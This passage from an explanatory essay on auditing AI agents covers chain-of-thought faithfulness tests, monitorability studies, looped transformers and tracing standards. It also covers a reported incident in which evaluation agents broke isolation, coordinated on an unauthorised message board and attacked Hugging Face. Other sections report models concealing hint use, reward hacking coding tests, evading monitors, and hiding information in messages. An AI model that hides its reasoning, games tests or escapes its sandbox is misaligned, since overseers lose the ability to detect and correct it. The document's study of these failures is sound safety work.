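An auditor can look up why a Tree of Thoughts agent rejected an alternative, but a ReAct log may not contain any rejected alternatives, because ReAct doesn't require the agent to consider more than one option.

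Agents also get their goals from different sources. SayCan works on a user's command, while Voyager has the model propose a new objective whenever working memory lacks one. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes long-running agents that watch for changes and give themselves maintenance tasks, such as replacing an out-of-date procedure. An auditor of such an agent would need to know why it created each task as well as how it carried the task out.

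### One label, several mechanisms

Fan and Lan give more reason not to rely on the names of components. Their review covers ten historical architectures, eight families of general software for running agents, and forty-two recent systems that each implement a particular mechanism. They warn that developers use a word such as "memory" for parts with quite different control and failure behaviour. The descriptions and possible faults below illustrate the five kinds of memory they list:

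| What "memory" may refer to | What it contains | One way it could mislead an agent or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The saved state of a run at one moment | It omits how the agent reached that state |
| Event log | A list of what happened | The agent may never read it |
| Searchable store | Notes the agent can look up | The search may return the wrong note |
| Active context | The text in the current prompt | The scaffold may have cut out something important |
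| Skill library | Programs the agent can run again | One faulty program may affect many tasks |

Fan and Lan compare mechanisms by asking what information each one uses, what triggers it, what it controls, what persists afterwards, what happens when it fails, how it learns and how it manages resources. They then assign two codes to each match between an old mechanism and a new one.

The evidence code describes how the new system is related to the older architecture. E1 means the modern source explicitly credits the older architecture. E2 means the new system implements a similar structure. E3 means it solves a similar control problem with a different organisation. E4 means the two are arranged alike, but nothing suggests that one influenced the other.

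The depth code describes how much of the mechanism works in the new system:

| Code | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A component called "reflection" |
| D1 | A function that software can call | A basic interface for storing and retrieving memories |
| D2 | Explicit stored information and components | A stored record of an intention |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically changes what the agent does | KnowNo, a robot planner that asks for help when it is uncertain |
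| D4 | Experience that changes how the mechanism works in future | AgeMem, which learns how to manage its memories |

The codes are independent. A paper can cite Soar as its inspiration and implement very little of it, and a team can develop a sophisticated version of the same mechanism without knowing about Soar.

Nine of the ten historical architectures had at least one modern counterpart at D3 or D4, and six of those had one at D4. The tenth was Hearsay-II, in which separate programs contributed to a shared partial solution. Its counterparts reached only D2. These are the best cases Fan and Lan found, so they don't show what a typical agent contains.

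The difference between D2 and D3 is especially important to an auditor because an agent at D2 may have a field labelled "intention" that its control loop ignores. The auditor would find the goal in the expected place but couldn't rely on it to predict behaviour. Fan and Lan observe that what is missing is often the intention's authority over the agent's actions, not another stored field. A BDI agent's interpreter has to act on its intentions, but a scaffold may only paste an intention into a prompt, and the model may or may not follow it.

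A note written in ordinary language can also have different effects in different prompts. "Be careful with refunds" might lead a model to request a receipt in one conversation and refuse a valid refund in another. Although the note is easy to read, the auditor has to test it to find out what it does.

Reaching D4 doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to inspect either. In ACT-R, an inspector can use the history of how memories were used to calculate why one was more available than another. If a trained model chooses which memories to keep, part of the explanation is in its weights. SkVM, another system in the review, can turn a repeated procedure into code that runs without calling the model. Later runs of that procedure then contain no written reasoning, much as learned rules shorten a trace in Soar, but an auditor can still read the code.

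Fan and Lan describe their codes as provisional. One person assigned the codes, and Fan and Lan claim no independent check of whether another coder would agree, though they provide material for a second author to recode every D3 and D4 claim. The exact scores therefore deserve caution, but the warning about labels is based on documented differences between the systems, not on the scores.

All this supports a limited version of the location premise. If developers use the same scaffold, an auditor knows where to find prompts, tool calls and saved states in each agent. Two agents that share only a high-level design, such as a diagram with boxes for memory and planning, may store their goals in different places and may not act on the goals an auditor finds.

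### Templates from cognitive science

In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), Liu, Arumugam and colleagues argue that designers should copy arrangements that already work, either from theories of human thought or from established algorithms. Their templates are diagrams of models and tools, with arrows showing what each passes to the next. The Modular Agentic Planner, for instance, has separate modules for dividing up a task, proposing actions, checking for errors, predicting results, evaluating them and coordinating the work. Its designers based it on theories of the brain's prefrontal cortex.

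Another of their examples turns a method from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, into a template. For each possible action, one model estimates the expected loss from choosing it and another estimates how much the agent would learn. With five actions, this produces ten numbers, and a formula converts them into a probability for each action. An auditor could repeat this calculation exactly. But as with MYCIN's certainty factors, it is unclear what the numbers mean, because the language models that produce them may not have calculated anything like an expected loss.

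Liu and colleagues state several times that templates make agents more interpretable, and they promise "a tremendous degree of interpretability", but they don't test this. The experiments they cite measure how well agents perform tasks such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or guessing words in Wordle, not whether people can find faults in the agents or predict what they will do.

A common architecture could still plausibly help auditors locate some functions. An auditor who knew the template for the Modular Agentic Planner would know which module should catch errors. The auditor could test whether that module does so by replacing all its verdicts with "no error found". If the agent's plans and success rate stayed the same, the module was contributing little.

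*COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents score a proposed action for digital sovereignty, carbon use, legal compliance and ethics. Each agent also explains its score, but these explanations are still weak evidence. The paper claims that the design preserves interpretability and traceability, but it used only automated evaluation and acknowledges that people have not yet validated the system.

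In its published example prompt, the model must write the score before the explanation. Language models write text in order, so the written explanation can't have influenced the score. The model might still have worked out a reason internally and then reported it accurately, but a reader can't tell from the output whether it did. If the explanation came first, it could affect the score.

### Testing whether written reasoning affects the answer

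A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can affect that answer because the model takes the reasoning as input while producing the rest of its output. Researchers can test directly whether it does by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs remain if someone buys three boxes of 12 and eats four. It writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 4 = 32". A researcher changes the first result to 38 and lets the model continue from there. If it answers 34, it used the written result. If it still answers 32, it may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like this in 2023, along with tests that cut the reasoning short. They found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks, and that larger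 models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

Researchers also test whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. They give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Some switches would happen without the hint, because a model's answers vary. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to one of the other two options eight times. Those eight switches average four per option, so chance probably accounts for about four of the 40 switches to the hinted option, leaving 36 that are due to the hint. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in nine of those 36 cases, its faithfulness score is 25%.

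In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models acknowledge in their written reasoning that they used a hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for following an incorrect hint. It learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

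Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The same Claude model did badly on one test and well on the other, but the tests measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, so their figure estimates how often Claude admits to a particular influence when there is one. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs of questions, so their figure estimates how often a particular kind of contradiction occurs. Neither figure is a general percentage of how much of Claude's reasoning is true.

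A model's written reasoning is much more likely to contain the steps that matter if the model needs to write something down to carry out the calculation. It can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without any working. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, repeated the experiment with more complicated hints and found that the reasoning almost always revealed their use. The causal premise is therefore more plausible for a long calculation than for a quick choice or a bias that needs no explanation.

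### Monitorability

An auditor can catch misbehaviour without a complete account of the model's reasoning. If a programming agent writes "the tests check only one case, so I'll return the expected value", that sentence shows that it is cheating. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if it contains enough information to detect misbehaviour, even if it is incomplete.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors on agents that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that could read both the agents' reasoning and their actions caught about 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with about 60% for a monitor that could read only the actions.

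Later that year, researchers from several AI companies and institutes, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a joint paper on monitorability. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the paper described written reasoning as valuable but "fragile". The paper argued that transformers need to write things down to solve sufficiently long problems, and that they often do so even when they don't need to. But training that rewards only correct answers could make the text less readable, and training that penalises unwelcome thoughts could remove them from the text but not from the model. New architectures could also allow long reasoning without any text. The paper urged developers to measure monitorability and consider it when training and releasing models.

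Early in 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions. This was encouraging because it suggested that they had little control over their written reasoning, which makes it better evidence than a carefully edited statement would be.

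Forkast reports that control over written reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that monitorability fell across most output lengths.

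*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's account of how it tested Astra. Some tests did not try to influence the model's behaviour, while others gave it an incentive to avoid detection. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. The company stresses that these findings came largely from the tests with such an incentive, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

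In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This probably reflects some real improvement, since OpenAI also reports better results on several other tests. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because Astra wrote less about what it was doing. Checking this would require a count of harmful actions that didn't depend on the written reasoning.

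The same problem affects a measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) of how often Astra thinks about how people will grade or monitor it. The measure originally had a less specific name, but six days after publication OpenAI revised the section to emphasise that the measure counts only thoughts in the written reasoning. A model that stopped writing about its graders would score lower even if it took them into account just as often.

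OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on a model's written reasoning. The J-lens is one candidate, although it misses some things too.

### Models that reason without writing it out

An ordinary transformer has to write out long calculations because it has a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer can use some of its layers several times before it produces the next word, so it has less need to write out its calculations.

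Suppose each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. A model with 60 layers can then complete 60 successive steps between one word and the next. A looped version that runs 40 of those layers five times can complete 20 + (40 × 5) = 220. For a calculation with 200 successive steps, the ordinary model would have to write something partway through, but the looped model could finish without writing anything.

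Another approach replaces some of the words in a model's reasoning with numbers. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a model to feed its final list of activations back in as the next input, instead of first choosing a word. The model could then continue reasoning in a form that a person couldn't read as text.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers safety experts' concern that Astra uses looped transformers. Several were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies, which they expected to copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard for monitorability.

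It is unclear how much looping contributed to the fall in Astra's monitorability. Forkast links looping to less readable reasoning, while the experts in Fortune did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways. Researchers would need to train looped and ordinary versions of one model on the same data and compare their reasoning on the same tasks.

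Researchers found the Sokoban network's planned paths even though it ran its layers three times for each move, so looping doesn't make a model impossible to inspect. But finding them took detailed work on one small network, whereas anyone can start reading a chain of thought immediately.

In 2023, Sumers and colleagues considered an extreme version of this change, in which a future model could propose actions, simulate the results and choose between them inside its network, with no intermediate text. They thought this unlikely in the near future. If it happened, the scaffold would still record what the agent received and did, but not most of the decision cycle.

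### Standard traces and what they leave out

A common format for records could save auditors work whether or not the reasoning is readable. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracking operations in computer systems, now includes conventions for language models and agents. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually the identifier of the operation that started it. In the shopping example, one span would cover the whole request, with a separate span beneath it for each call to the model and each search.

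The conventions also provide standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. A program that finds slow or failed searches can therefore work on agents from different developers, which supports the transfer premise for this kind of checking. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, similarly helps with evaluations by saving the messages, tool calls and scores from different tests in one format.

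A span resembles an entry in GPS's trace, but it records which operation started another, whereas GPS recorded which goal each goal served. A span may therefore reveal little about an operation's purpose. For example, the span for the catalogue search might link it to the customer's request, but only the prompt or the written reasoning would show that the model was looking for a waterproof version of last year's shoes.

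Logs may also lack the model's prompts and replies, which OpenTelemetry's conventions make optional to record because they can contain private information. Two agents can follow the same standard even if one saves everything the model read and wrote and the other saves only the timings and names of its operations. An auditor should check which kind of log they have before concluding that an agent did nothing suspicious.

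There is some evidence that people can interpret agents' records consistently. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues developed a list of 14 ways groups of language-model agents fail and had experts apply it to the agents' traces. The experts' agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They had refined the definitions together first, so this doesn't show how well a newcomer would apply them.

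Finding the cause of a failure is harder. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested automatic methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive mistake in only 14.2%. The same year, researchers at Patronus AI had people label 841 errors in 148 traces based on OpenTelemetry. The best language model they tested scored 11% at identifying both the type and the location of an error. Newer models may well do better, but these studies show that mistakes can be hard to find even in a well-organised log.

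None of these studies shows that a standard format helps auditors, because none of them gave auditors the same runs in different formats. That comparison would be fairly easy to make. Software could convert each trace into a plain list of events with the same content, and researchers could compare how many errors auditors found in each version.

### What the records of an attack could establish

A harder test of such records came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and published its findings in August.

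METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Findings like these depend on records that cover the whole group. A separate log for each agent could show that it posted a message, but an investigator would have to connect the logs to discover which agents read the message and acted on it. Ordinary parent-and-child spans wouldn't link them, because no agent had officially started the others' work.

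The amount of material was also a problem. A person spending one minute on each of 70,000 items would need almost 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read them all. Investigators who need an answer sooner have to sample the records or search and summarise them with software. Either way, they could miss a rare but important message.

The agents' motives were less certain than their actions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Both motives can lead to many of the same actions, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. The 700 agents may also have acted for different reasons, some to investigate the scorer and others only in response to messages.

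Investigators could test METR's explanation by running copies of the agents in a sealed simulation and telling some of them exactly how the scorer worked. If those agents attacked much less often than the others, the result would support the explanation. Debrief used a similar method to explain the decisions of simulated pilots, but it only had to replay one agent's decisions at a time.

Since the incident, OpenAI has begun monitoring all work in which Astra models use tools and alerting people who can stop it. The monitors read full records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, so the fall in Astra's monitorability also affects this safeguard.

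## Proposals to build capable systems from inspectable parts

Some AI safety researchers have proposed choosing an architecture that makes a system easy to inspect, whereas developers usually choose one for what it can do and leave auditors to inspect the result. The researchers' designs divide a system into limited parts that exchange readable messages, and confine anything opaque to places an auditor knows about.

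### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's February 2023 announcement, *Cognitive Emulation*, proposed systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each part was meant to do what the corresponding step of human reasoning would do, without copying the brain neuron by neuron. Developers could build each part from ordinary code or a neural network, provided that nothing unexplained happened in the background.

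The announcement uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some of it, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and record where they used it. The model for this was the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default and makes programmers mark any code where that guarantee doesn't hold.

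Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the parts as libraries of "macros", procedures for human-level tasks, supported by models trained for specific purposes. Users could read and edit the steps, and a person would stay involved. The trained models would remain opaque, but each would do a narrower job than a general language model. The design was also meant to keep the whole system's abilities at a roughly human level, so that it couldn't become dangerously capable unnoticed.

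The company's December 2024 roadmap made emulation the last of five stages. By then the company had a platform for running short programs that call language models, and an early version of its own programming language for writing them. The next stage was to combine many such programs without losing track of what they did. The roadmap cited Voyager, the Minecraft agent that saves its skills as code, as both an inspiration and a warning. Voyager began with sensible skills such as "craftChest" and ended up with "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely". Each skill is readable, but a library of overlapping skills is hard to oversee.

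A later stage called for "empty" language models, which would learn patterns of reasoning before any facts. Developers could then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. The company couldn't afford to build one, so it worked on adjusting existing models instead. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture, announced that the project was winding down. Companies close for many reasons, so this isn't evidence that the idea was wrong. But the roadmap had left its most important claim, that people could build broadly capable systems this way, for the final stage.

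### A world model, a specification and a checked policy

A more formal design comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad separates learning about the world and about what people want from planning, and planning from acting. The process would go roughly like this:

1. AI programs help people build a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant parts of the world behave.
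2. Other AI programs help people write a specification, which states in the terms of that model what must and must not happen.
3. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions.
4. A model checker tests whether the policy meets the specification throughout the world model.
5. Representatives of the people affected review the result and decide whether to deploy the policy.

The world model and specification are readable, and a record shows who has reviewed each change. The policy can stay opaque, and so can the AI programs that suggest models or speed up the checking. Suggestions from these programs could affect how long the checker took, but not whether its verdict was correct.

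Since nobody knows exactly how the world behaves, the world model is a set of possible models, and the policy must meet its requirement even in the worst of them. Suppose a robot must get one gallon into the two-gallon jug with a probability of at least 90%. Its engineers know only that each action succeeds with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, independently of the others. A plan with two actions has a worst-case success probability of 0.95², or about 90.3%, so it meets the requirement. A plan with four actions does not, because its worst-case probability is about 81.5%, even though it would succeed 96% of the time if each action's probability were 0.99.

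The plan depends on several hypotheses. People must be able to understand a world model that is accurate enough for the task, as they understand existing science. They must also find readable conditions that imply safety, and checking must become fast enough to be practical. If any of these hypotheses is wrong, davidad expects the problem to show up before deployment and the project to fail harmlessly. That is plausible if the checker is too slow, but less convincing if the world model is incomplete, because a policy could exploit the gap and still pass every check. The proofs about BDI agents similarly depended on assumptions about sensors and motors.

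One commenter noted that a program capable of finding such a policy would also tend to exploit any weakness in the specification. Another thought the project far too ambitious and suggested starting with much simpler simulated worlds. People may also be unable to read a specification, since they struggle with formal statements of a few hundred lines. On this point, davidad replied that Google's code has billions of lines, each reviewed by at least three people. This shows that an organisation can review a very large formal text, though reviewed software still contains bugs.

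According to a note from March 2024, the draft had been largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme at the British government research agency ARIA. That May, he and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published a more general version called "guaranteed safe AI", which kept the division into a world model, a specification and a verifier.

### Readable modules and limited models

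In a forum proposal for inherently interpretable architectures, each module would have a fixed function, and people could read its computation as well as its messages. The module might compute directly on a graph of concepts and relations, for example. Auditors wouldn't need a second AI system to translate, which removes the risk that the translator would mislead them. Any attempt to deceive people would also have to appear in the graph.

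The research method is the most useful part of the proposal. Researchers would start with a small system, predict what it would learn from given data and how quickly, and enlarge it only while their predictions held up. They would enlarge it in smaller steps as it approached human abilities. Wrong predictions would show that the researchers lacked understanding of the system, even if they could draw a tidy diagram of it.

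The proposal describes aims and candidate techniques, not a finished system, and says that practical obstacles may make some of its aims unachievable. One candidate is the discrete autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into symbols from a fixed list. An auditor could follow rules that use these symbols, but the autoencoder, which is itself opaque, determines when each symbol applies. If it has learned to use the same symbol for cups and bowls, a rule that seems to be about cups will also affect bowls.

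In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a different way to make models readable by design. They trained small transformers with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so each unit had few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This is progress on legibility, but it concerns single steps of a computation rather than a system's overall goals.

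Other designs split planning, memory and execution among limited models. They draw on Eric Drexler's open agency model, in which separate components propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out. Each component could be a person, ordinary software, or an AI model with restricted memory and actions. The components would communicate in ordinary language at first and in structured data later. One such design would start with existing technology, so it would look much like today's agent scaffolds, except mainly for the restrictions on what each component can see and do. If the planner can't act and the executor sees only its current task, each has less opportunity to pursue a long plan of its own. The models inside the components would still be opaque.

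### When readable parts combine

These proposals all rely on a version of the argument that people can audit a whole system if they understand every part and can read every message between parts. Both conditions are hard to meet, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that people can audit the system.

An exchange about a related project shows how hard it is to understand every part. In *Goal*, Mayer proposes designing the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training produce them. The code would stay the same while the system's model of the world grew. A commenter replied that it would be impractical for programmers to enter every fact, such as that tyres are black. But if the system learned its facts from unlabelled data, its world model would fill with numbered entities connected by probabilities, and its goals would refer to those entities.

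Mayer answered that even this would be an advance on neural networks, and that designers who understood the algorithm could force it to learn more readable structures. Programming languages do something similar by leaving out "goto", which jumps to another place in the program and makes its logic hard to follow. The commenter expected only a small gain, because an image classifier written as five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names would still be very hard to understand, even if it were a little easier to analyse than a network with 100 million weights. This objection is strong, because the algorithms that train and run neural networks are already short and well understood. With a readable learning algorithm, the difficulty lies in understanding what it has learned.

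Messages can also contain more than a reader sees. In 2017, Casey Chu and colleagues studied a network that had learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. It restored details of the photographs that were not visible in the maps, because it had stored them there as faint variations in colour. Training had rewarded accurate reconstruction, and the network learned to achieve it this way without being designed to hide anything. Messages in words can hide information too, though they leave less room for it. If a message has ten places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choice of words can carry any of 1,024 signals without changing the apparent meaning.

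Even fully understood parts can combine into behaviour that no single part reveals. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking absurd prices for a book about flies. One seller's price was always 0.9983 times the other's, and the second seller's was always 1.270589 times the first's. Suppose the second seller starts at $50 and both update their prices in turn:

| Round | First seller | Second seller |
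|---|---|---|
| Start | | $50.00 |
| 1 | $49.92 | $63.42 |
| 2 | $63.31 | $80.45 |
| 10 | $424 | $539 |
| 50 | $5.7 million | $7.3 million |

The real price passed $23 million before someone intervened. Each rule is a single multiplication and makes commercial sense. The first seller slightly undercuts the second, and the second adds a margin to the first seller's price, perhaps intending to buy the first seller's copy if an order comes in. Prices grow exponentially because the product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, a number greater than 1 that appears in neither program.

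An auditor who had both rules could discover this with one calculation, so the composition objection doesn't show that the whole system is impossible to audit. But the auditor has to check how the parts interact as well as inspect each one. Ten modules have 45 pairs to check, and fifty have 1,225, not counting loops through three or more modules. A model checker can examine modules together, but ten modules with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states.

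Building a system from familiar parts doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe either. Conjecture argued that society has a lot of experience in building safe systems out of people, and that emulations of human reasoning could benefit from it. A commenter objected that people don't know how to build companies whose leaders behave safely, citing the race to develop AI. The commenter on Mayer's post described a similar failure inside an AI system, in which the world model, planner and evaluator could each work as intended while the system as a whole carried out a plan to wipe out humanity.

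### An opaque part that makes the decisions

A system can also have a readable frame but leave nearly all the important work to an opaque model. Suppose a program for the jug puzzle logs the state, lists the six possible moves, uses a language model to pick one and then carries it out. The frame ensures that every move comes from the list, but ten moves in a row allow more than 60 million sequences, and the reasons for choosing one of them are hidden inside the model. Counting calls to opaque models would therefore be a poor way to measure how much "Magic" a system contains, because a single call may determine the outcome.

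A better test is to replace the opaque part with a random choice among the options the frame allows. If the system still works, most of its competence came from the readable part. If it fails, the auditor knows that the opaque part needs further study.

The open agency architecture deals with this problem best, at least in theory. Its checker tests what the policy would do, so nobody needs to know why the policy would do it, and the auditor can concentrate on the world model and specification. Cognitive emulation has no comparable check. It relies on dividing the work into steps so small that no opaque step matters too much, and developers would have to show that this is true of each system.

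### The cost objection

Explicit designs may be less capable than trained networks. Conjecture conceded that its approach was a slower route to general AI. It noted that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of specialised human work. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit more computing power usually overtake systems built on human knowledge eventually.

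Writing the knowledge down takes a lot of work. If each rule took four hours, as it did for the engineering adviser SACON, a million rules would take about 2,000 working years. Gao and colleagues instead trained sparse models to be readable, and reported that these needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

There is good evidence that separating a system's functions need not weaken it. Among the examples davidad gives is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. In DeepMind's 2017 tests of AlphaGo Zero, adding a separate search to plan moves raised the network's Go rating from about 3,055 to 5,185, a gap so wide that the network alone would almost never beat the combined system. But MuZero's world model isn't designed for people to read, as davidad acknowledges, so these results support building systems from separate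 parts without showing that those parts can be readable.

Since 2020 the leading chess engine, Stockfish, has combined a hand-written search with a small neural network that judges positions, and it has won most of the major computer championships. By 2024 its developers had removed the readable, hand-written rules for judging positions but kept the explicit search.

Readable models do better on some narrower tasks. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones when the data consists of meaningful categories, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. Her examples included a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. This doesn't extend easily to raw images or open-ended conversation, where nobody has a short list of meaningful categories.

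Supporters can reply that full competitiveness isn't necessary. A hospital or power company might accept a slower or less versatile system if it could check the system properly, as airlines accept the cost of certified flight software. Developers could also make only the top-level plan readable and use opaque networks for perception and movement. These are good reasons to build such systems for particular uses, but doing so wouldn't much reduce the risk that worries supporters most, which is that somebody else will build a more powerful system without the restrictions.

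Conjecture explicitly assumed in its roadmap that society would choose not to go straight to superintelligence. In a discussion of the roadmap, Leahy called the choice between readable and unreadable systems ultimately political. A critic thought it was a bad idea to depend on regulation here, because the boundary between the two was vague and the incentive to trade readability for capability was huge.

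### Would a well-understood design speed up AI?

The commenter on Mayer's post had the opposite worry, that an inspectable architecture might work too well. They expected a directly designed intelligence to need far less computing power than current methods, so many more people could run it and it would be harder to govern. They also expected it to learn faster from less data, leaving less time to study mediocre systems before powerful ones arrived. Their most extreme example was publishing the code of a misaligned superintelligence, which would be extremely useful for safety research but also catastrophic.

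Mayer agreed that efficiency would make governance harder and proposed keeping any working code secret. The commenter suggested that researchers could avoid the problem by assuming a known form for the world model, such as the one in Soar, and working out how to align a system that used it. If nobody can work out how to align an architecture that already exists on paper, inventing a better one is unlikely to help.

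This objection and the one about cost can't both be true of the same finished system. But nobody knows yet which will apply, and a team that expects to fall behind could still discover something that speeds up its competitors. Conjecture withheld most technical details for this reason. The secrecy may have been prudent, but it also prevented outside auditors from learning the design or testing the claims made for it.

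### Shared designs and shared world models

None of these proposals needs a common architecture to work. A single hospital could use a checked policy or a library of readable macros even if no other organisation did. The claimed benefits come from making goals and steps explicit, limiting what each part can do and, in the open agency architecture, checking the policy. If other organisations adopted the same design, the main benefit would be sharing the work of learning it and building its tools.

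Cognitive emulation borrows from a design that is already common, the human mind. People have long experience of how others reason and make mistakes, and Conjecture hoped that this knowledge would apply to its systems. This version of the transfer premise would hold only if the emulations failed in human ways. An emulation that reasoned like an accountant on ordinary cases but not on unusual ones would be especially misleading, because its auditors would think they understood it.

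In the open agency architecture, once people have reviewed a world model, they can use it to check many policies. This reduces the work of checking each system as well as the work of learning the design, so it could save much more effort than reducing the learning alone. But an error in the world model would affect every policy checked against it.

Adoption also affects whether a proposal is worth pursuing. One commenter on Conjecture's announcement argued that small research groups do most good by producing components that others can add to their own systems, such as interpretability tools. The commenter thought cognitive emulation was so disconnected from other work that it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another replied that a field without a solution should welcome unusual approaches. Conjecture has since wound down, so the parts of its proposal most likely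 to be useful are those that don't require the whole design, such as the rule that developers should mark every place they rely on computation they can't explain.
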